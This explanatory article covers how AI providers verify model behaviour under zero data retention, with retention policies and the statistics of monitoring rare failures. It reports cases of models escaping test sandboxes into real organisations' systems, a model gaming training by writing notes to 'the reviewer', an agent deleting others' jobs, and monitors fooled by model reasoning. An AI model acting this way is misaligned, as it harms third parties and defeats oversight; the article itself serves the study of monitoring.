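# Verifying that a deployed AI behaved well when no conversation records are kept

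## What "no conversation records" means in practice

Companies that offer AI services usually keep a copy of each conversation for some time. These copies are the usual evidence of how a model behaved, and an investigator would start with them if a chatbot had given someone dangerous instructions or an automated assistant had entered a database without permission. Some services keep no copy, or keep one that the provider cannot open. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need such services because they handle confidential material. With these services, the provider, its customers and any regulator need another way to find out whether the AI behaved well.

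A transcript is the stored text of a conversation. If the model works as an agent, running programs or operating other software to carry out tasks, the transcript also includes its actions and the tools it used. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts (whatever the user or the user's software sends to the model) or responses after processing a request, usually with stated exceptions.

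### From prompt to deletion

Suppose an employee of an insurance firm asks a hosted model to summarise a claim. The request travels over an encrypted connection to a data centre, where software decrypts it and loads it into memory, since the model cannot ordinarily work on encrypted text. The model produces its reply a few characters at a time and the server sends it back. None of these steps requires long-term storage. However, the model retains nothing between requests, so it can answer a follow-up question only if it is given the earlier part of the conversation again. Either the provider has stored that text, or the insurer's software keeps it and resends it each time.

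While the text is in memory, automated checks can run on it. The usual tool is a classifier, which labels a conversation, for example as harmful or harmless. A classifier can block a reply immediately, even if nobody stores the text afterwards.

OpenAI's rules for its API (the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model) separate stored data by purpose. Application state is the data that a product feature needs to work, such as a saved thread or an uploaded file. OpenAI uses abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, to enforce its usage policies. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

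Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the rules for retained conversations with the company's most capable Claude models. By default, no employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic automatically deletes each conversation after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. So even where transcripts exist, most are probably deleted without human review.

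### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Short retention means that the provider keeps readable transcripts for a fixed period, commonly thirty days, and then deletes them. Until then, the provider does have conversation records. Its systems can search them, its reviewers may open some of them, and a thief or a court could obtain them.

In its plain sense, zero data retention (ZDR) means that the provider doesn't keep the text of a conversation. The provider holds the text in memory in readable form while the model processes it, then discards it. The customer has to trust the provider's promise to do this, because from outside, a server that has deleted a conversation looks the same as one that has secretly saved it. ZDR doesn't restrict the customer, who may well keep a full copy.

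Some deployments keep a transcript in storage that the provider cannot read. It may sit in the customer's own cloud account, or on the provider's machines under an encryption key that the customer holds. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the AI consultancy Convective, describes these as separate trust models, since the vendor does not store the data in the first and stores it encrypted in the second. A customer-held key is not enough on its own to keep the provider from reading the transcript. The provider's software often needs permission to use the key before it can process the data, so the protection depends on which programs and people can request decryption, and whether the customer can refuse. The key also protects only the stored copy, because the model needs readable text when it answers.

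When a model runs on the user's own hardware, such as a phone, a laptop or a company's server, the text need not leave it. The provider then learns nothing about the conversation unless the software sends data back, although the device may keep a full transcript. This only works with models that the developer is willing to release and that fit on the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models as hosted services, and many products that advertise local processing send harder requests to a server.

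### Who can get zero retention

ZDR is a product for businesses, which have to apply for it. OpenAI requires prior approval and extra conditions, and the approved customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported in August 2026 that the controls do not apply to ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro).

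Anthropic sets similar limits on zero data retention (ZDR). It offers ZDR to some enterprise customers of its API, subject to approval, and excludes beta products and its Claude for Work plans unless it has agreed otherwise. The consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) fall under separate terms, with retention. ZDR is also available for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation and only for accounts that qualify. If a developer at a ZDR company signs in with a personal account, ZDR doesn't apply, and the session's transcript is handled like any other from that account.

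### What stays behind

"Zero" describes the ordinary case. Both companies list a good many things that outlast the request.

| What remains under ZDR | For how long | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier results | No period given | Anthropic |
| Prompts and responses from sessions flagged for a policy violation | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review; no period given | OpenAI |
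| Account, usage and billing data | No period given | OpenAI |
| Saved conversations, if the customer uses that feature | Until the customer deletes them | OpenAI |
| Uploaded files, if the customer uses file storage | Until the customer deletes them | Anthropic |
| Cached calculations from earlier prompts | Up to 24 hours | OpenAI |
| Audio replies | 1 hour | OpenAI |
| Replies generated in the background | About 10 minutes | OpenAI |

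Most of the short-lived items are kept for engineering reasons and are of little use for checking behaviour a week later. A cache saves the model from reprocessing a long document that the customer sends repeatedly, and temporary storage holds a background job's answer until the customer's software collects it.

State stored by product features matters more because it can amount to a full transcript. Even with OpenAI's ZDR setting switched on, several features, including saved conversations, hosted agents and file storage, may keep application state. Claude Code is stricter, and Anthropic's servers block features that would need to store prompts or responses. When a model searches the web or calls an outside tool, data can also reach the operator of that site or tool, which follows its own retention policy.

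Billing data is still kept because ZDR covers only customer content, and OpenAI does not count account details, usage statistics or invoices as content. These records can show that a customer used a model heavily on a particular night, but not what the model said.

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images its scanner flags for manual review, even under zero data retention, because the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

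The two-year exception for flagged sessions is the most relevant row in the table for judging how a model behaved, but it provides skewed evidence. Anthropic may keep the conversations that its systems flagged, but the violations they missed are gone, as are the harmless conversations needed to measure how often the systems raise false alarms. The flags also concern breaches of the usage policy, which mainly sets rules for customers, so a polite and confidently wrong answer about a drug dose might well not be flagged.

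### Why anyone would want to keep nothing

Professional confidentiality is the reason businesses stress most for not wanting conversation records kept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 businesses. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are cleared to see such material but a provider's reviewers are not. A firm that lets another company hold sensitive data also has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Good security at the provider does not remove either problem.

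Once a provider has deleted a conversation, nobody can steal it from the provider or force the provider to hand it over. If the customer keeps logs, those can still be stolen or subpoenaed.

Customers also worry that an employee might read stored conversations out of curiosity or for money. Limiting access to approved reviewers and keeping tamper-proof logs make this harder and leave a record of any access, but deleting a conversation makes it impossible from then on.

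People may also be less candid if they expect a record. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) writes that "People talk to AI about increasingly personal things" and compares these conversations to those people have with doctors and lawyers. This is the judgement of OpenAI's chief executive, not a measurement, but it is plausible. The concern about candour applies most to private individuals who confide in a chatbot, and they cannot get zero data retention (ZDR).

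### The retention dispute of 2026

Until June 2026, a business with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement could generally expect it to cover each new model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required that everything customers sent to or received from them be kept for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. The rule also applied on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it overrode earlier ZDR agreements. Older Claude models stayed under the old terms. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

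Anthropic argued that some attacks only show up across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can spread over many sessions that each look innocent. A classifier that checks each request without a record of earlier ones is unlikely to detect these attacks. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the decision "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

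OpenAI, by contrast, promised on 19 August to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the Wall Street Journal took the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. That may be right, but OpenAI also agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time misses things. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The companies still differed over who should hold the text in the meantime.

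On 1 September, Anthropic changed its policy and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, and flags go to their staff without requiring review by Anthropic's. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presented the change as a response to complaints, and Anthropic said that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found retention difficult. In the same announcement, Anthropic still insisted that effective detection requires storing text for a meaningful period.

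Both replacements have since reached customers. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to Convective. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described the release as a public beta, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come. Each company presents its system as compatible with ZDR, but both systems require someone to store text. In OpenAI's case, encrypted records of some exchanges stay in the customer's storage for 30 days, so a business that says it uses AI under "zero data retention" may have a month of partial transcripts in its own account.

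The June rule still applies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default retention period of at least 30 days for every Fable and Mythos model, including the 5.2 versions of 9 November. The temporary ZDR option covers eligible customers' internal business applications on the Fable models, and Anthropic may withdraw it. OpenAI's promise is also limited, because the company may make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers with prior written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the conversations its classifiers flag and have people read them.

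## What "it behaved well" claims, and what transcripts add

A company that says its AI behaved well may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. The examples in the table are about a hospital's chatbot.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation was fine | On Tuesday the chatbot gave a particular patient the right dose | The full text of that conversation, and someone able to judge it |
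| Failures are rarer than some rate | Fewer than one answer in 10,000 gives a wrong dose | A representative sample, a definition of failure, and a way of judging answers whose own error rate is known |
| No failure of a given kind occurred | The chatbot never showed one patient's records to another | A check of every conversation that misses almost nothing |
| The safeguards were running | The classifier that looks for wrong doses ran all year | Evidence about the software: which program ran, with which settings, and whether it ever stopped |

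People can easily offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another. A company doesn't need to read any conversations to show that its classifier ran all year, since that is a fact about software. But the classifier may have missed half of what it should have caught. Likewise, a hospital could truthfully report a very low rate of wrong doses in a year when one wrong dose killed a patient.

The claim that no failure of a given kind occurred is the hardest to support, because a single unchecked conversation could refute it. People also tend to ask for this claim after an accident.

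None of this necessarily requires stored text. A live classifier can keep only a count of failures, as long as someone decided beforehand what to count.

### Three test cases

In case A, the AI gives one user a dangerous answer. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a toddler, and the AI replies with ten times the safe dose. Any pharmacist would see the problem from that exchange alone, and the parent may still have a copy. But it is one exchange among millions, and a classifier built to catch malicious users would probably ignore it because the parent's question was innocent.

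Case B is a cross-session failure, meaning harm that appears only when someone reads several conversations together. OpenAI's example of an attacker who spreads questions over separate conversations is one such failure. The model can also be at fault without an attacker. Suppose a bank's assistant gives slightly worse advice to customers with foreign names. Each reply would look reasonable, and only comparing many of them would expose the pattern.

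Case C is a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic met something like this in February 2026 while training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when the task instructions had never mentioned one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. It's hard to imagine anyone writing a classifier for such notes in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a more mundane example, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A filter for dangerous content would probably have missed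 that.

### Reading across requests

Anthropic's main public reason for keeping customers' conversations for 30 days is case B. The company was studying retention before the dispute of June 2026. By 2 April it had completed an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to the update log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks.

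Anthropic's August risk report describes a version of case B in which the customer is the victim. Someone obtains a customer's account or access key and turns the model against the customer's own systems, data or staff. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen such attacks in production and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real use, but it doesn't show how many attacks the company missed or how much damage the ones it caught would have done.

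The cross-request argument supports keeping text only long enough to connect the sessions, so a fixed window of a few weeks makes sense. It also doesn't require a person to read anything, since software can do most of the comparing. If the provider knows the pattern in advance, it might even discard the text and keep only a few labels from each conversation, such as the topic and the account, though it would then miss attackers who don't fit that pattern.

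### The argument from later questions

A more ambitious argument for transcripts concerns failures that nobody knew to check for, and it has three premises. People recognise some failures only long after they happen. To find out whether such a failure occurred, someone has to go back through the old transcripts and look for it. Nobody can do that once the provider has deleted them. If all three premises hold, a provider that keeps no transcripts can never find some failures, however good its live checks are.

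The best-documented evidence that people recognise failures late comes from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026. The records came from testing and training, not customer conversations, so a zero-retention agreement with a customer would not have applied to them.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the following day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told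 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity either.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first scan had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider scan that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training exercises and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts).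 A first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The office of US congressman Greg Casar had asked Anthropic in a letter whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. To say yes, Anthropic would have to make the hardest of the four claims, and the fourth incident shows how difficult it is to answer reliably even with the transcripts.

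So people do recognise some failures late, but it is much less clear how often this happens with customers' conversations. The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and their task was to break into something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried a test with such mixed signals about what was real.

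### Whether a new question needs the old text

Anthropic changed its verdict on the incidents between July and September, and it needed the transcripts to do so. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company largely believed this.

After a longer study of the three original incidents, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had been biased towards believing in the simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Staff reread the models' written reasoning, examined their internal activity and re-ran them from points partway through the transcripts. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. If it had kept only its July findings and deleted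 the transcripts, nobody could have properly revisited that judgement.

Some new questions don't need a transcript, though. Network logs can show that a machine contacted the outside world, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed those more thoroughly too. Investigators can also test a model directly for a certain failure, if the model still exists. Testing would show what the model tends to do, which may be enough to decide whether to fix it, but not what happened to a particular user in March.

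Old transcripts are most clearly needed when a safeguard turns out not to have been running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people had used the platforms in that time. The setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer and the flag records did not show what the classifiers would have caught.

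Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could run the check late. Another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screened everything the contractors had written during those eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web reported that they found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

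This is decent evidence that nobody used the gap to get serious help with a weapon, as long as Sonnet 5 did not miss much. Without the transcripts, Anthropic would have known little more than that the safeguard was off. The exchanges belonged to contractors rather than customers, but the same fault in a zero-retention service would leave the provider unable to run the check afterwards. Anthropic concluded from the episode that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

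### What a missing record costs

The August risk report also describes a case with no transcript. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started subagents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, the programs people had set to run there. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company found out through the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

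Here the company could see the harm without a transcript, but it couldn't tell why the agent had caused it. The right fix depends on the reason. An agent that misidentifies its own jobs needs better information or tighter permissions, whereas one that knowingly deletes other people's work has a more worrying fault.

A transcript might not have settled the matter. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had the models' written reasoning and still could not be sure what they believed, partly because models do not always write down everything that influences them. But a transcript would have shown investigators what the agent had read before it acted, which instructions it was following and whether it had noticed that the jobs belonged to someone else.

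It may still be possible to check an AI's behavior after the provider deletes a conversation, since the customer may hold a copy. If the AI was working as an agent, the systems it worked on often have their own records, such as a list of which jobs disappeared and when. In a zero-retention service, only the records that the provider alone held are permanently lost.

### How long would be long enough?

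If the argument from later questions is right, it justifies keeping transcripts for much longer than 30 days. Anthropic found the January incident in August and the April one in late July. Under a 30-day limit, both records would have been deleted before anyone looked for them. When the company discovered the classifier gap, it would have had about one of the eleven months of conversations left to review.

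The flagged conversations that Anthropic may keep for longer help little with case C, because a failure that nobody had imagined will mostly be in unflagged ones. Keeping transcripts for 30 days is therefore a reasonable way to address many cross-session attacks, but it works poorly for unforeseen failures. To catch those failures in customers' conversations, a provider would have to keep harmless-looking transcripts for many months, which few of the banks and law firms that objected to 30 days would accept.

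### Keeping transcripts is not the same as checking them

Anthropic had records of all four incidents from the day they happened, but for months nobody there noticed that its test logs contained real break-ins. It looked only after events at OpenAI prompted it to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cites this against the company's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, and asks why anyone should be confident that Anthropic would notice the next problem.

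Anthropic acknowledged at the end of August that it had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. A company can therefore keep every transcript and still know little about what they contain. A provider that checks every reply as it goes out and stores nothing may well know more about everyday failures, such as the wrong dose in case A, than one that stores everything and reads almost none of it.

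Reviewing transcripts doesn't guarantee finding bad behavior, either. The first scan missed the January incident. In a separate problem with training exercises, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. When the company tried some new after-the-fact monitors on the incident transcripts, they missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most serious of those it has studied in depth.

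Live checks would have helped more. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors, which can stop an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied. Such checks can run without stored conversations, but Anthropic built the new monitors after seeing what had gone wrong, and could test them against the incidents because it still had the transcripts. The transcripts helped Anthropic design the checks as well as find the failures.

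The July review could not have happened without transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure would still have prompted Anthropic to ask whether its own models had done something similar, but Anthropic would have had nothing to search. At least two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, so there's a fair chance nobody would ever have known.

It also matters who can read the transcripts. If only the company can, it can check itself, but outsiders have to take its word for the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether the company's reasoning is coherent but can't check it against the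 underlying records. METR negotiated more access for the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it, for an initial eight weeks with an option to extend.

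## Why rare failures are hard to rule out

Suppose a hospital keeps every transcript from its chatbot, and its pharmacists read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no wrong doses. The chatbot could still be giving a wrong dose in one of every 500 conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no wrong doses about 13% of the time.

### The rule of three

If a chatbot fails in a share p of its conversations, the probability that n conversations chosen independently at random contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate if it would produce a review with no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n conversations with no failures is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

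The pharmacists' 1,000 clean transcripts only rule out rates above about one in 333. To support the claim that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains a wrong dose, they would need to read 30,000 transcripts and find no wrong doses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean transcripts. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person.

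Finding one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations read. A company that finds one failure therefore has to read about 4.7 million conversations to support the claim that three million clean ones would have supported.

The probability that the true failure rate is below the 95% confidence bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else people know about the model, such as how it did in testing. The bound applies to the failure rate, so the number of failures also depends on how many conversations the service handles. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

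### When the rule breaks down

The rule works only if the sample is random, the reviewer misses nothing and the conversations are independent. Real reviews usually fall short of all three conditions.

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. Conversations that a classifier flagged or that users volunteered are not a random sample. Even a very large collection can be unrepresentative. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. The analysis can show how chatbots behaved with those people, at least one of whom died by suicide, but not how often chatbots behave that way among hundreds of millions of users. Some conversations may have no chance of selection. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitoring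 of its own staff's AI use does not cover every agent and can be turned off in simple ways.

If the reviewer catches only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n conversations with no detected failures rises to 3/(sn). A reviewer who misses half of failures needs six million such conversations to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated replies to people in distress for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

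Automated reviewers can systematically miss the worst cases. Anthropic found that the after-the-fact monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Having the same monitors read more wouldn't fix this, because they would probably make the same mistake each time.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which covers rare problems such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in seven million on the rate of such problems. That bound assumes the monitor catches every case, which is hardest to accept for scheming because a scheming model would presumably try to look harmless to the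 monitor.

Failures are not independent when they share a cause. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic studied, four of the seven runs were attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the same exercise, and all four attacked the same company. Failures in customers' conversations can cluster in the same way. Suppose 100,000 users have 30 conversations each, and the chatbot fails every time with a few users and never with the rest. A review that finds no failures in all three million conversations then counts as only 100,000 independent observations, so it rules out failure rates above about three in 100,000 users.

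The model also has to stay the same while a company collects its three million clean reviews, because reviews of one version are only indirect evidence about the next. The company may not have long, since Claude Fable went from version 5 to 5.2 in five months.

### Why someone has to read the flags

Most companies couldn't afford to have people read millions of conversations, so they use classifiers. Suppose a classifier screens one million conversations, of which ten contain a real failure. It detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It will flag nine of the ten failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so more than 99% of its flags will be false alarms.

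In a footnote, OpenAI compares using a classifier to find rare failures with screening people for a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the classifier's false alarms, but it would also miss more real failures.

The classifier is still useful if someone can read the flagged text. At two minutes per conversation, a person could read the 1,009 flagged conversations in about 34 hours and find nine of the ten failures. Reading all one million would take more than 33,000 hours.

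If nobody can read the text, the company has only a count of 1,009 flags. The number of false alarms varies by chance, typically by about 30 either way, so a month with ten failures looks just like a month with none. The company also can't warn the nine users who got a bad answer or work out what set off the false alarms.

A second classifier can do some of the reading. If it also had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its errors were independent of the first one's, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. In practice, both would probably wrongly flag many of the same texts, such as a crime novel or a toxicology student's homework. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that filters out false positives, and it still sends researchers about 50 agent sessions a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

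Anthropic's late check of its contractors' conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts. The Next Web put the total at around 133 million exchanges, which makes about nine flagged transcripts per million exchanges. Account records could have explained many of the flags, but staff had to read the text to clear the 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming.

### Correcting for false alarms

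A company that can't read the flags might try to subtract the false ones. Let q be the share of conversations that the classifier flags, s the share of real failures it detects and f its false-positive rate. Real failures contribute ps to the flagged share, and harmless conversations contribute (1 − p)f. So q = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example, q is 0.1009%, f is 0.1% and s is 90%, and the formula gives the correct failure rate of one in 100,000. The calculation uses only a count of flags and the classifier's false-positive rate and sensitivity, so it can be done without transcripts.

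To use this formula, the company has to know the false-positive rate, f, extremely precisely. Suppose it believes f is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%. The classifier will flag about 1,109 conversations, and the formula will give a failure rate of about 12 in 100,000, which is twelve times the true rate. If f is really 0.09%, the formula will give about minus 10 in 100,000, which is impossible. In both cases, the error in f is 0.01 percentage points, about ten times the failure rate the company wants to measure.

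Measuring f that precisely takes a lot of labelled text. If a company tests its classifier on 100,000 conversations known to be harmless, it will see about 100 false flags, and its estimate will typically be off by 0.01 percentage points through chance alone. To reduce the typical error to one in 100,000, the size of the true rate, it would need about ten million conversations. Someone also has to establish that those conversations are harmless.

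The false-positive rate also changes with what people talk about. A classifier that looks for dangerous chemistry will raise more false alarms when students are revising for exams. A company can measure the rate again on a recent sample if it has transcripts. Otherwise, it has to assume that its old figure still holds.

An error in the detection rate, s, affects the estimate much less. If s is 80% but the company believes it is 90%, its estimate will be about 11% too low. But s can be close to zero for a kind of failure that nobody anticipated when building the classifier, and no correction to the estimate can account for failures the classifier never flags.

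The formula works well for common failures. If one conversation in 100 contains a failure, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f shifts the estimate by only about 1%, so a service without transcripts could track common failures reasonably well from counts alone.

### Reviewing a small share of the traffic

Even when companies keep transcripts, they often review only a fraction of them. If a monitor reviews a random share c of the traffic and a failure occurs k times, the chance that it misses every occurrence is (1 − c)ᵏ. At 0.2% coverage, a failure has to happen about 350 times before the monitor has an even chance of seeing it at least once.

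*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives coverage figures for the company's internal traffic. The last two columns below show how many times a failure would have to occur for the monitor to catch at least one instance, assuming it samples traffic at random and detects every failure in its sample.

| Internal traffic | Share reviewed | Occurrences for an even chance | Occurrences for a 95% chance |
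|---|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 | 1 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 3 | 11 |
| Output with reasoning that shows signs of tool use | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| Other traffic that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 350 | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 3,500 | About 15,000 |

It makes sense to review 25% of high-impact actions and 0.02% of ordinary traffic, since monitoring should focus on where a failure would do the most damage. But people may misjudge where that is. According to the commentary, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, so coverage has probably improved.

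The company's later scan of 481 million transcripts shows how little even a large sample might have found. A random 0.2% sample, about 962,000 transcripts, would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs in which Claude attacked real systems. A reviewer who found no such runs in that sample could have concluded, by the rule of three, only that there were probably fewer than 1,500 in the full set.

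This calculation treats each run as one item. A monitor that samples individual requests is more likely to pick up part of a long run. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. If a run includes 1,000 requests, a 0.2% sample has about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. But that request might be a harmless step such as listing files, and the monitor would need the rest of the run to determine what the agent was doing.

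### Published failure rates

Companies have published rates for some serious problems in real use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of severe distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
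| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

How rare something seems depends heavily on whether it is measured per message or per user. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% of them is at least 560,000 people a week, whereas one message in 10,000 sounds negligible.

These figures describe the users' state, and a user in distress may well get a good answer. OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards in these areas by 65–80%, but it didn't publish how many remained. It did publish absolute scores for sets of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, where the new model met the standards 91–97% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the scores don't measure how often the model meets the standards in ordinary use.

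OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates significantly. For example, its estimated rate for psychosis and mania is 0.01% of messages, and a false-positive rate of 0.01% could produce that figure even if no user showed signs of either. OpenAI didn't publish its detection system's false-positive rate with the estimates.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the model's own behaviour. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe cases include confirming a user's delusions or inventing information.

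Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, this would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user having acted on a false belief. They regard such figures as a lower bound, since people who later regret following the AI's advice may never return to tell it.

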